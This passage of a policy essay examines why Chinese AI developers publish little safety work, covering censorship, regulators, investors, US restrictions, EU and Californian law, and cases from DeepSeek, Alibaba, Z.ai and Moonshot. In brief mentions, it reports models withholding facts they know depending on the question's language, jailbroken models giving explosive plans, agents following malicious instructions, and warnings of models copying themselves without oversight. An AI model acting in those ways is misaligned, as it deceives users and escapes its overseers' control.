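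Publishing safety work could put off foreign customers, mainly if the company steers its models' answers heavily. A bank in Frankfurt might not care how its customer-service software answers questions about Tiananmen, but its managers would probably dislike reading Alibaba's own account of how it chose those answers. According to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), a summary of an East Asia Forum article, many governments and users distrust Chinese models because of censorship.

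That distrust doesn't seem to cost the companies much business, though. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) makes this point, and Colville and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 87% of 292 European AI users were willing to use Chinese models. Companies may still worry about government contracts, where politics matters more. But fear of losing customers over censorship seems unlikely to stop a whole industry from publishing its safety work when customers already know about the censorship and buy anyway.

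### Outsiders have already measured much of it

Open weights make secrecy about political training partly pointless, because outsiders can test the models. *R1dacted* (2025) gave QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored, and QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17% to 41% of their answers balanced. The American broadcaster CBS News also covered the subject in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026).

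Outside tests leave some doubt that a company's own report would remove. For example, the 13 refusals from QwQ-32B provide no evidence about steering. Frank's first comparison of 46 models used eight prompts per condition and suggested that Moonshot's Kimi K2 censored Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than matching Western ones. With 32 prompts, the gap shrank to nine points.

Results also depend on who runs the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 diverged from a group of mostly Western models on Chinese topics, but the version hosted by Amazon did not. Downloaded weights also don't include the filters around the Chinese service or the instructions the company gave its staff.

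A company can ignore or dispute all of this. anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes how Interpretic AI, a firm that distributes its own uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B, tested the model's political answers. anoni.net found no public response from the Qwen team by 1 November. Alibaba could fairly object that Interpretic AI had an interest in the result, but it could hardly make that objection to its own figures. Still, foreign customers can already learn roughly how a model behaves, so a company's report would mostly add detail and an admission of intent. The detail would matter more in Beijing than to those customers.

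### How Alibaba published a political category

Qwen3Guard looks like a direct counterexample, since Alibaba publicly released a safety classifier with an openly political category. The Qwen3Guard report defines "Politically Sensitive Topics" as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, history or public figures that are "demonstrably untrue" and could mislead people or damage society. On its face, this is a rule against disinformation that an American company could adopt.

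The test results suggest that the category is broader in practice. The Qwen team built an in-house set of 1,412 political prompts and 4,038 responses in Chinese, and scored classifiers on how well they caught harmful items while avoiding false alarms. On the prompts, the three sizes of Qwen3Guard scored between 84 and 89 out of 100 in their strict setting, while classifiers from other developers scored between 6 and 48. The best of these other classifiers scored 87 on a Chinese translation of ordinary harmful prompts, so it had no general difficulty with Chinese. Perhaps the other classifiers had not learned to detect political falsehoods. Their definitions of harm may also have differed from Alibaba's.

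Evidence from Taiwan favours the second reading. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested classifiers on Taiwanese material for a telecom company's laboratory. Of Qwen3Guard's 21 false alarms, 18 were on political content, most of it ordinary discussion. The sample is tiny, and Taiwanese politics is one of the hardest tests for a mainland Chinese product, but the errors are consistent with a classifier trained to treat political talk itself as suspicious.

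Alibaba published the tool, its scores and a respectable definition, but described the political test set only as in-house. It published another of its test sets online, this one on models' reasoning. This weakens the claim that censorship stops companies from publishing safety work, but fits the narrower claim that censorship leads them to leave out the prompts and labels that would show which political content is off limits.

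### Frontier tests contain little politics

Tests of whether a model can break into a practice network or help someone grow a dangerous virus don't involve political topics such as Taiwan, so a company can publish the results without describing its refusal training. Z.ai has published results of this kind, and DeepSeek included safety material in a paper in *Nature*. Fear of exposing censorship is therefore a poor explanation for the missing cyber and biology results, which are a large part of what the invisible-work hypothesis covers.

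Safeguards are a partial exception. If a company reports that its model knows too much about virology, readers will want to know what stops the model from sharing it. The same classifier or filter may also block political questions. The company could report only how well the safeguard works on biology, but a full technical description would be harder to publish without revealing the political filtering.

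Tests for deception could be even more awkward. Frank found that Z.ai's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English, but refused to answer questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese. The model had the facts and withheld them because of the question's language. A thorough study of whether a Chinese model conceals information it has would soon find this behaviour, and the company would have to either report it or explain why political concealment did not count.

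Censorship can plausibly explain much of why Chinese AI companies publish so little about training data, sample prompts and refusal rates by category, nearly all of which is content-safety work. It might also explain why some research on deception and safeguards is missing. It does very little to explain the missing dangerous-capability results, because a company could publish those without revealing any of its political rules.

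## Does admitting risk bring trouble at home or abroad?

If a company publishes a finding that its model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, officials in Beijing and Washington learn that it has built something dangerous. A cautious company might prefer not to tell them this, even though the finding reveals nothing about Chinese censorship.

### The argument from regulators and investors

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relay the report and an explanation from Sarah Sun, who runs AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore. Sun said that OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly because doing so helps them raise money,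 while Chinese companies avoid talking about risk because regulators in China are wary of AI threats and investors are reluctant to back a risky model.

The part about regulators is more convincing. By July 2026 Beijing was reportedly considering whether to keep the most powerful future models from public release. A company that hopes to give its next model away has an obvious reason not to announce that the model is very good at hacking. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes a similar, earlier case in the United States, where the Trump administration debated how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of safety and national security concerns. The models' abilities might have caused that delay regardless of what Anthropic published, but the episode gives companies little reason to be open about risks.

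On the other hand, Chinese officials have written many of these risks into their own documents. China's 2025 emergency response plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on LessWrong. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has said that many Chinese regulators trained as engineers and understand the danger of losing control of AI. Such regulators would not be shocked to hear that a model had tried to copy itself. They might still react badly to learning which model it was, because a hazard in a product with millions of users needs a decision sooner than one in a planning document.

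The idea that admitting risk scares investors fits the known cases poorly. DeepSeek's money in 2025 came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, so it had few outside investors to scare. Z.ai has had public shareholders since it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and it has still published tests of dangerous capabilities since then. A start-up halfway through a funding round may be more nervous than either company.

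### What happened to companies with a known risk

Chang and Hsiao give no example of a company that regulators or investors punished for admitting a risk. The Log4j case isn't one either, since Alibaba Cloud's offence was telling the ministry too late. Public examples might be rare even if Sun is right, because officials can show displeasure privately by phone, and companies that expect trouble will not admit risks.

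At least one Chinese company has been praised at home for a paper in which it admitted risks. In its 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek said that its R1 model was "relatively unsafe" without external risk controls, and that open models are easy to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their restrictions. People in China celebrated the paper and it trended on social media, according to tech360.tv, which drew on the South China Morning Post. But they were celebrating a Chinese company's appearance on the front page of *Nature*, and probably few had read the safety results. The case shows that admitting a weakness need not spoil a national success. A company that made the same admission without such a success might be received less well.

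Outside organizations have also publicly linked companies to risks. In July 2025 the state research institute CAICT released safety ratings for 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated nine of the 15 as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable". The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory went further, naming two DeepSeek models in a warning that AI systems might copy themselves onto other machines without human oversight.

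All three companies kept releasing models after getting a poor rating from a state institute, so a similar result in a company's own report probably wouldn't have stopped them either. But CAICT relies on an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part in its tests. It may leave names out of most of its results because companies then cooperate more readily, which would modestly support Sun.

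### Who talks about frontier risk in China

SemiAnalysis, the firm that counted the companies' safety results, also reviewed 102 texts by Chinese experts and officials. It found that 86% of the technical scientists' texts discussed frontier risks, compared with 23% of the officials' texts. It found that five of the nine founders or chief executives of the leading companies had said nothing publicly about frontier safety.

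The figure for scientists shows that the subject is not taboo in the way that Tiananmen is. The officials' figure may be lower simply because people who write about AI policy also have to cover jobs, industry and data protection. Still, an executive who takes cues from official writing would find frontier risk missing from about three-quarters of it. The other four leaders did say something about frontier risk, so executives can raise it if they want to.

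Some of the Chinese scientists most outspoken about AI risk run state-backed institutions. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists Huang Tiejun, head of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai laboratory, among them. Zhou also co-wrote the laboratory's public risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which assesses the frontier risks of advanced models and had reached version 1.5 by February 2026. Beijing evidently tolerates detailed publication on severe risks, at least from an institution it backs. Companies have less political protection and more to lose commercially, so they may not have as much freedom to publish.

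A blog post by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, gives a rare view from inside a company. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the post, which went viral in September 2026. Liu predicted that AI would match his own specialist programming within a year, described the industry as a "cruel arms race", and imagined a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He wrote quite freely about the dangers of AI and cut himself short only once, worried about the censors, while describing a future communist society. The post is one engineer's personal writing and contains no test results, but it doesn't read as if his employer had banned the topic.

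Liu also wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI open and cheap, and that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control it. Readers who share that view may associate long reports on a model's dangers with unfriendly American companies. That association could discourage Chinese companies from publishing such reports, even if no government official objects to them.

### Warnings as a Cold War tactic

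SemiAnalysis found that Chinese state media treat American warnings about AI as a Cold War tactic. Commercial media do much the same. A June 2026 article for the Shanghai news site Guancha, *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), described American "security" talk as a familiar routine, applied first to Huawei's equipment, then to TikTok's data and then to DJI's drones. The article accused OpenAI and Anthropic of playing up a Chinese threat to get Washington to crack down on their competitors.

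The government's replies to Washington are milder but take the same position. In Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson accuses the United States of stretching the concept of national security to hold back Chinese companies. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the commerce ministry says Chinese AI companies have consistently provided "safe and reliable services" to users around the world.

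This criticism puts Chinese companies that discuss their own risks in an awkward position, even though it isn't aimed at them. If Alibaba published a finding that its newest model gave real help with a biological weapon, it would contradict the ministry that defends it, and American officials would soon quote the finding. Executives would see the problem without an explicit order. A reassuring result would support the ministry's case, so the political climate gives companies a reason to publish good results and hide bad ones.

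### What Washington has done

Foreign restrictions are a major concern for the Chinese industry. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, Asia Society found that export controls and blacklistings had replaced tariffs as the main grievance, and that people asked for removal from a blacklist more often than any other goodwill gesture. The US government has acted several times against individual developers.

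In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a company on that list. Later in 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the list. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that the Trump administration had held off on doing so to avoid friction with Beijing.

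In a June 2026 dispute over the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", Alibaba and Baidu strongly rejected the label, as Liu (2026) reported in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*.

According to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026), the White House accused Moonshot on 22 July 2026 of building Kimi K3 with improperly used Nvidia chips and of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. It also threatened sanctions. A later government advisory, summarised by ExecutiveGov, accused six companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and argued that distillation is common in both countries, as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* records.

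Two days after the accusation against Moonshot, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek, but allows exceptions on request, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The department did not publish the order until 20 October. Congress had already restricted DeepSeek in the defence act for fiscal 2026. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* shows that the act's definition of "covered" AI names DeepSeek and High-Flyer.

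### Did any of this depend on what companies published?

The stated grounds for these actions were military ties, copying, chips and the security of government supply chains. Homeland Security didn't specify the threats behind its ban, as Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) notes. The delay in adding DeepSeek to the Entity List had to do with trade diplomacy. Publishing a safety report would probably have neither helped nor hurt any of these companies.

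Safety findings matter in Washington, but American officials can get them without the companies' help. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for government evaluations of Chinese frontier models, two months before DeepSeek's admissions in *Nature*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, then examined DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* warned that the models' security weaknesses might affect US national security.

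Advocates of tougher policy then cite results like these. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a Washington think tank's report on seven Chinese developers, cites CAISI's finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. It recommends that the US government publish an assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release, and that the Department of Energy set up a classified testing programme. CNAS counted three published government assessments in June 2026. Just Security, an online forum on security law and policy, later counted five and used them to argue for restrictions. These arguments were made without the companies' own results, which could also have supported them and might have been harder to dismiss as propaganda.

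The foreign explanation also fits the timing poorly, because few people in Washington would have read a Chinese safety report before DeepSeek's breakthrough release. A week after that release, Singer (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called DeepSeek a "previously little-known" start-up. Fear of American reactions to safety findings therefore explains very little of the silence between 2021 and 2024.

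Staying silent has drawbacks too. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades, and DeepSeek failed again a year later. People are also left to guess what companies have. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good models that they haven't shown anyone. When DeepSeek did publish a paper in *Nature*, Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, said it had set a "very good example", according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025). But an American academic's approval or a nonprofit's failing grade won't change whether a company is on a blacklist, so a company that cares mainly about American officials has little reason to publish or to fear publishing.

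The fear makes more sense for information that outsiders can't get by testing the model. A full account of how a company taught its model to refuse requests would have to include the source of the example answers. If some came from Claude or GPT, publishing the account would give the US government evidence of distillation. A report on a hacking test might reveal that a military university helped run it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations of military ties, and neither would want to publish a list of test partners that raised new questions. These are guesses about what such reports might contain. They would explain why a company leaves out its methods, but it could still publish a model's score on a biology test.

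Z.ai fits the explanation about trouble abroad better than the one about investors. It has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, so it has less to lose in Washington than Moonshot or Alibaba, and it has published more on dangerous capabilities than its competitors. But it's a single company, and its managers may care more about the subject.

### Could the same fear stop the test?

A company that worries about a bad test result can keep the result private, or it can choose not to run the test, in which case there is no unpublished work to find.

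Some invented numbers show how close these two outcomes are. Suppose a company values what it would learn from a bioweapons test at 10 units. It expects an alarming result 30% of the time, and it thinks one would do it 100 units of harm if officials or the press found out. A private result has a 10% chance of leaking.

| Choice | Average value to the company |
|---|---|
| Don't test | 0 |
| Test and keep the result private | 10 − (0.3 × 0.1 × 100) = 7 |
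| Test and publish whatever comes out | 10 − (0.3 × 100) = −20 |
| Test and report the result to the authorities | 10 − (0.3 × 100) = −20 |

This company tests and keeps quiet, which fits the invisible-work hypothesis. But if the chance of a leak rises above one in three, or the law requires the company to report what it finds, it is better off not testing. Fear of scrutiny therefore supports the hypothesis only when it is strong enough to stop the company from publishing but too weak to stop it from testing. Leaks do happen. The public knows about DeepSeek's private evaluation only because someone talked to a newspaper.

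Under Chinese rules, the duty in the last row arises mainly from hacking tests, which can reveal flaws in the company's own software that it must report to the industry ministry. A manager who wants to avoid trouble might decide not to look for flaws.

Outside testing has the opposite effect. If CAISI or CAICT is going to examine a model anyway, its developer gains from finding the worst problems first, while there is still time to fix them. A private check before launch would be even more valuable if an American assessment followed within 72 hours of every release, as CNAS wants. Companies therefore have good reason to test privately for what outsiders test, mostly jailbreaks, obedience to malicious instructions and help with cyberattacks, but much less reason to look for deception in a model that no outsider can access.

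The table also leaves out a fifth choice, which is to test and publish only the reassuring results. On these numbers, 70% of results would be reassuring, and a company could release those at little risk. Yet Chinese companies have published very few reassuring frontier results. They may worry that if they published three good reports and then no fourth, readers would assume the fourth result was bad. Or they may not have run enough tests to have many good results to publish.

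## Does competition make silence the cheaper choice?

Even a company with nothing to fear from any government might decide that a safety report isn't worth the trouble. Chinese developers release models quickly. In *Eight Days in China*, White (2026) counted five new models from five labs in one week of April 2026. A manager competing at that pace will want to know whether a safety report would bring in more than it costs.

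### Four costs of publishing

The most obvious burden of publishing is staff time, but only for the write-up, since a company with unpublished results has already run the tests. Suppose each write-up takes four people three weeks. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 415 full-time staff, who together work about 20,000 weeks a year, so twenty write-ups would take about 1% of their time. The work would fall on a few specialists, though, and Asia Society found that Chinese labs already spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips. Delaying a launch until the report is ready could hurt the company far more, because a rival may release something better in the meantime. But a company can launch first and publish a month later, as several have done.

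Publishing can also hand methods to rivals. A training technique that makes a model refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones improves the product, and a competitor could copy it. A test score is much less useful to a competitor. If a Z.ai model scored 60% on a virology test, knowing that wouldn't help Moonshot build anything. A company also can't easily claim both that its safety work is too valuable to share and that nobody would pay for it. A copied safety method mainly hurts its inventor if customers care about safety, and if they do, good safety results should win customers.

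A company that publishes its results may lose customers by showing them a weakness. If one company reports that attackers get past its safeguards 8% of the time and its rival reports nothing, a careless buyer may choose the rival, whose true rate could be 30%. The first company to publish takes a risk that would mostly disappear if they all did. Listed companies may also worry about their share price. The Standard's *Zhipu apologises for three GLM-5 missteps, unveils compensation plan* reported a one-day fall of nearly 23% in Z.ai's shares around the time it apologised for a badly managed launch. But the shares had risen steeply beforehand, and the apology may not have caused the fall.

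Silence protects a company less when anyone can download and test its model. CAISI (2026) finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release and found that the safeguards allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks.

Finally, a report may help people misuse the model. The owner of a closed model can block a successful attack before describing it. An open-weight developer can't block it in copies people have already downloaded, so it has good reason to withhold the wording of the attack, though not the success rate. Alarming capability results are harder to publish safely, because an attacker could use the score alone to choose which model to download. Developers therefore have a respectable reason to withhold their worst findings, but it doesn't apply to reassuring ones.

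A reassuring score with no description of the method would therefore cost a company almost nothing to publish.

### What American companies gain

Safety reports help American companies attract investors, recruits who care about safety, and cautious customers, and comply with the law. Anthropic has made safety part of its reputation. KGI's *Zhipu AI (2513.HK)* (2026), a broker's presentation on whether Z.ai is China's "emerging Anthropic", lists AI safety among the things Anthropic is known for, but introduces Z.ai through its links to Tsinghua University, its open-source technology and its focus on business customers. Safety can also attract staff. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in 2024 over the company's safety priorities and joined Anthropic.

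Z.ai has had no trouble raising money without that kind of reputation. Its market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to about $65 billion in mid-July, according to CAISI. That month, it sought about US$4 billion more from investors, according to The Standard's *China’s Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). A long safety report might have raised the price a little, but investors clearly didn't need one to invest.

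Customers don't seem to be asking for such reports either. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* notes that Z.ai regards the public sector as a significant source of revenue. A Chinese city government buying a chatbot will care whether the product has a filing number and whether it might say something politically embarrassing, but the government is unlikely to ask about bioweapons.

MiniMax is a better test because it earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China, according to Quartr's *MiniMax Group (100) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). If foreign customers rewarded published safety tests, MiniMax should have been among the first to publish them. Yet Z.ai, with its public-sector business, came closest to a proper dangerous-capability evaluation. One explanation is that MiniMax also sells consumer apps, whose users don't read technical reports.

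Apple may have influenced MiniMax more than any reader of safety papers could. In December 2024, it removed MiniMax's chat app, Talkie, from its App Store in some countries for about two months, without giving a reason. During that time, MiniMax changed some of the app's features, partly to improve its risk management. Commercial pressure can evidently lead to safety work that isn't published as a paper, though changing a chat app is quite different from frontier safety work.

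### How far EU and Californian law reaches

Legal duties could make publication worthwhile even if customers and investors don't care. Two sets of foreign rules matter most.

| Rule | Developers covered | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Those offering a general-purpose model in the EU | A summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" duties | Those whose model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train | No test results by law; sometimes summaries from companies that signed the Code of Practice |
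| California's SB 53, full duties | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million in the previous year | A safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments for each new frontier model |

The EU rules apply wherever the developer is based, and offering a model for download in Europe can be enough to bring it under them. They have already had some effect in China, where Z.ai has filled in and published the EU's template for describing training data. It ticked a box to say that it had obtained private text datasets from third parties. But the basic rules don't require safety tests.

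EU law requires developers of "systemic risk" models to test for severe dangers. They can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, covering risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese companies. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the law, but it doesn't require them to publish their results.

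Which Chinese models cross the EU's line depends on how much computing went into them. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the EU threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion total parameters, according to The Wire China (2026). The earlier Kimi K2 used about 3.2% of its parameters for each token. If K3 does the same, it would cross the EU threshold after training on about 19 trillion tokens, not many more than the 15.5 trillion K2 was trained on. Moonshot may well have duties in Europe that DeepSeek didn't have with V3.

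California's rules are much less likely to apply. On the same assumptions, K3 would need about 190 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The start-ups with public accounts also fall well short of the revenue threshold, with Z.ai making $105 million in 2025 and MiniMax $79 million. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu easily meet it, so whether the rules cover them depends on whether any of their models used enough computing power. They generally don't publish the figures needed to check.

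American companies therefore have a legal reason to publish, which most Chinese developers lack. The EU rules could add to the unpublished work, because a Chinese company could send EU regulators serious test results that nobody else sees. This seems a likelier source of confidential frontier-safety reports than the Chinese filing system, which doesn't require them. But the EU rules could account for reports only on the largest models, and only since August 2025.

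### What Z.ai and MiniMax told investors

Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required them to describe the risks of their business. MiniMax warned investors that advanced AI might develop unexpected abilities such as strategic planning or deception, and that competitive pressure could lead to harmful outcomes. MiniMax gave this warning while asking those investors for money, which weakens the argument that Chinese companies are afraid to mention frontier safety risks to investors. However, such warnings also protect a company if shareholders later complain, and MiniMax could have written one without testing its own models for deception.

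Z.ai was willing to publish a reliability score that made its product look good. It told investors that GLM-4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of any Chinese model and the second-lowest in the world on one public leaderboard.

Companies listed in Hong Kong also have to report each year on environmental and social matters. Z.ai's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) gives the company's electricity use to the nearest kilowatt-hour (1,124,032). Its chapter on AI ethics describes a committee that reviews models before development, a "Blue Team" that tests the company's defences, and a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms. Data labellers follow rules designed to fit "core socialist values". The chapter contains no results from any of this work.

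MiniMax similarly refers to "continuous security assessments" without giving a score. It does report that it had no product recalls for safety or health reasons, but this item in the exchange's reporting code is more relevant to makers of physical products.

These documents support part of the invisible-work hypothesis, since both companies describe safety work whose results they haven't published. But almost all of that work is content safety or ordinary data security. The closest thing to frontier safety in Z.ai's account is a filtering system meant partly to stop people from using its technology for cyberattacks, and Z.ai doesn't report how well the system works.

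### Why publish everything else?

Chinese AI companies are unlikely to be withholding bioweapons results as trade secrets, because they already publish work that is far more useful to a competitor than a safety score. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 explained how it trained a model to reason and described approaches that had failed. In July 2025 Moonshot published the training method that had kept its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 stable, along with the model's weights. Around New Year 2026 DeepSeek published a new design for the connections between a model's layers.

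DeepSeek's openness has limits. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company on a long list of disclosures. The first 15 concern training data, and DeepSeek got credit for only four of them. It explained how it generated artificial data and filtered out unsuitable text, but it didn't name its main public datasets or the suppliers of its licensed data. Roughly, it published what showed off its engineering and left out what might start an argument about copyright. It would probably withhold bad safety results for a similar reason, but that reason wouldn't apply to good ones.

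The best explanation for the puzzle is that capability papers attract users and staff, and safety papers don't. According to Stanford HAI, researchers at Chinese labs see open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. The success of open models also put pressure on competitors. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, yet the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. No Chinese company has put similar pressure on its rivals by publishing a bioweapons test.

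Competition is a good explanation for the lack of safety papers, but it may also explain a lack of safety work. If safety work brings in no users, staff or money, a manager has little reason to pay for the tests. The lack of reward suggests unpublished work only where a company has a private use for the results, such as fixing a problem before Apple or an American government tester finds it.

Even then, the company wouldn't need a separate safety paper. Its technical reports already contain long tables of benchmark scores, and adding a row for a biology or hacking test would take an afternoon. The company might still omit the row because engineers tend to copy the last report's format and marketing staff prefer impressive numbers. But when a reassuring result would be this easy to include, the simplest explanation for its absence is that nobody ran the test. Commercial incentives therefore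 better explain why companies don't do safety work than why they keep it private.

### xAI and Mistral

Some Western companies do much the same. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it published no safety report. About six weeks later it released one that included tests of biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. It may have had some of those results at launch, or run the tests after rivals' researchers criticised it. Outsiders couldn't tell which, just as they can't with Chinese companies that publish late.

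Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, is an even closer match, because it also releases open-weight models and says much more about what they can do than about their dangers. But it signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may be sending the AI Office safety reports that the public never sees. There is no comparable reason to suspect this of a Chinese company that hasn't signed the code.

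Some AI companies outside China also keep their safety work unpublished, but this is more uniform among Chinese companies. A few American companies publish a lot, so journalists and customers can criticize xAI for publishing less. No Chinese developer has yet published enough to make its competitors look secretive.

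## What happened when Chinese companies did publish?

Chinese companies have published enough safety material since 2024 to test the possible reasons for not publishing. If publishing exposes censorship, angers officials or scares investors, the companies that published should have suffered for it, or at least left out the parts most likely to hurt them.

### DeepSeek-R1 before and after peer review

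DeepSeek published its R1 paper twice, first as a preprint in January 2025. In the preprint, DeepSeek explained in detail how it had trained the model to reason but wrote almost nothing about safety. It mentioned a late stage of training meant to make R1 more helpful and less harmful, but gave no safety test results. The only figure related to safety was R1's score on a Chinese general-knowledge quiz, 63.7%, which was lower than the score of DeepSeek's older V3 model. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to safety training, which had taught R1 to refuse some questions, and wrote that R1 would otherwise have scored over 70%.

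The second version appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, after review by eight referees. According to the journal's editorial, reviewers pointed out that the paper lacked information about safety tests, such as an estimate of how easily someone could make R1 unsafe. DeepSeek responded by adding a safety section that compared R1 with its rivals.

DeepSeek tested R1's safety with several public benchmarks and its own set of 1,120 questions in Chinese and English. It also tested the model in 50 languages and against more than 2,000 jailbreak prompts, and reported results with and without the filter used in its online service. DeepSeek concluded that R1 without the filter was moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that the filter raised its safety to a high standard. It also admitted that a jailbroken R1 could write plans for making explosives, and that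 better reasoning made such plans more workable.

Peer review led DeepSeek to disclose some safety work it had already done and to do some new work. It had trained a safety scorer for R1 on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, which it must have done before the January launch. At least some of the tests came later, because they compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released five weeks after R1.

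The safety testing in DeepSeek's paper covered only content safety. DeepSeek measured whether R1 refused dangerous requests, but did not test whether it could break into a network or guide someone through growing a virus. The company reportedly also evaluated frontier risks privately, but DIGITIMES noted that the timing of that evaluation is unknown, so DeepSeek may not have had the results when it revised the paper.

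The paper fits the narrow version of the censorship explanation quite well. DeepSeek sorted its own test questions under discrimination, illegal conduct, harmful behaviour and ethics, with no separate heading for politics, although political content comes first in the national standard. It described its filter as a keyword search and then a review by another DeepSeek model, but didn't publish the keywords. A company can evidently publish a long safety section under Chinese censorship if it leaves a few things out. DeepSeek did so when it stood to gain a place in the world's best-known scientific journal.

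### The promises of 2024

In December 2024, a month before the R1 preprint, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments from an industry alliance linked to the state research institute CAICT. They promised to disclose how they manage safety and to explain what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and support research on frontier safety. In his Carnegie article, Singer saw the promises of Chinese and Western companies converging.

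The signatories had not agreed to publish test results, so a company could keep the transparency promise with a paragraph about its safety team. Even so, DeepSeek did not disclose that it had an AI ethics committee until December 2026, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, almost two years after signing.

Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had already made a stricter promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, when it joined OpenAI, Google and other companies in agreeing to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. The company still had not published one when the Future of Life Institute checked in June 2026.

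Seventeen companies publicly signed these promises through a body close to the state, so it is hard to believe that companies consider frontier safety unmentionable. They have been much slower to publish anything a reader could check.

### Hacking scores from Moonshot and Z.ai

Moonshot published a checkable figure when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and anyone who downloads them can try to restore the missing skills by training the model on the kind of material Moonshot removed.

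Still, Moonshot published a real safety result and outlined the method. To get both scores, it presumably had to compare a version of the model that had learned from the material with one that hadn't. It could easily have left that experiment unpublished.

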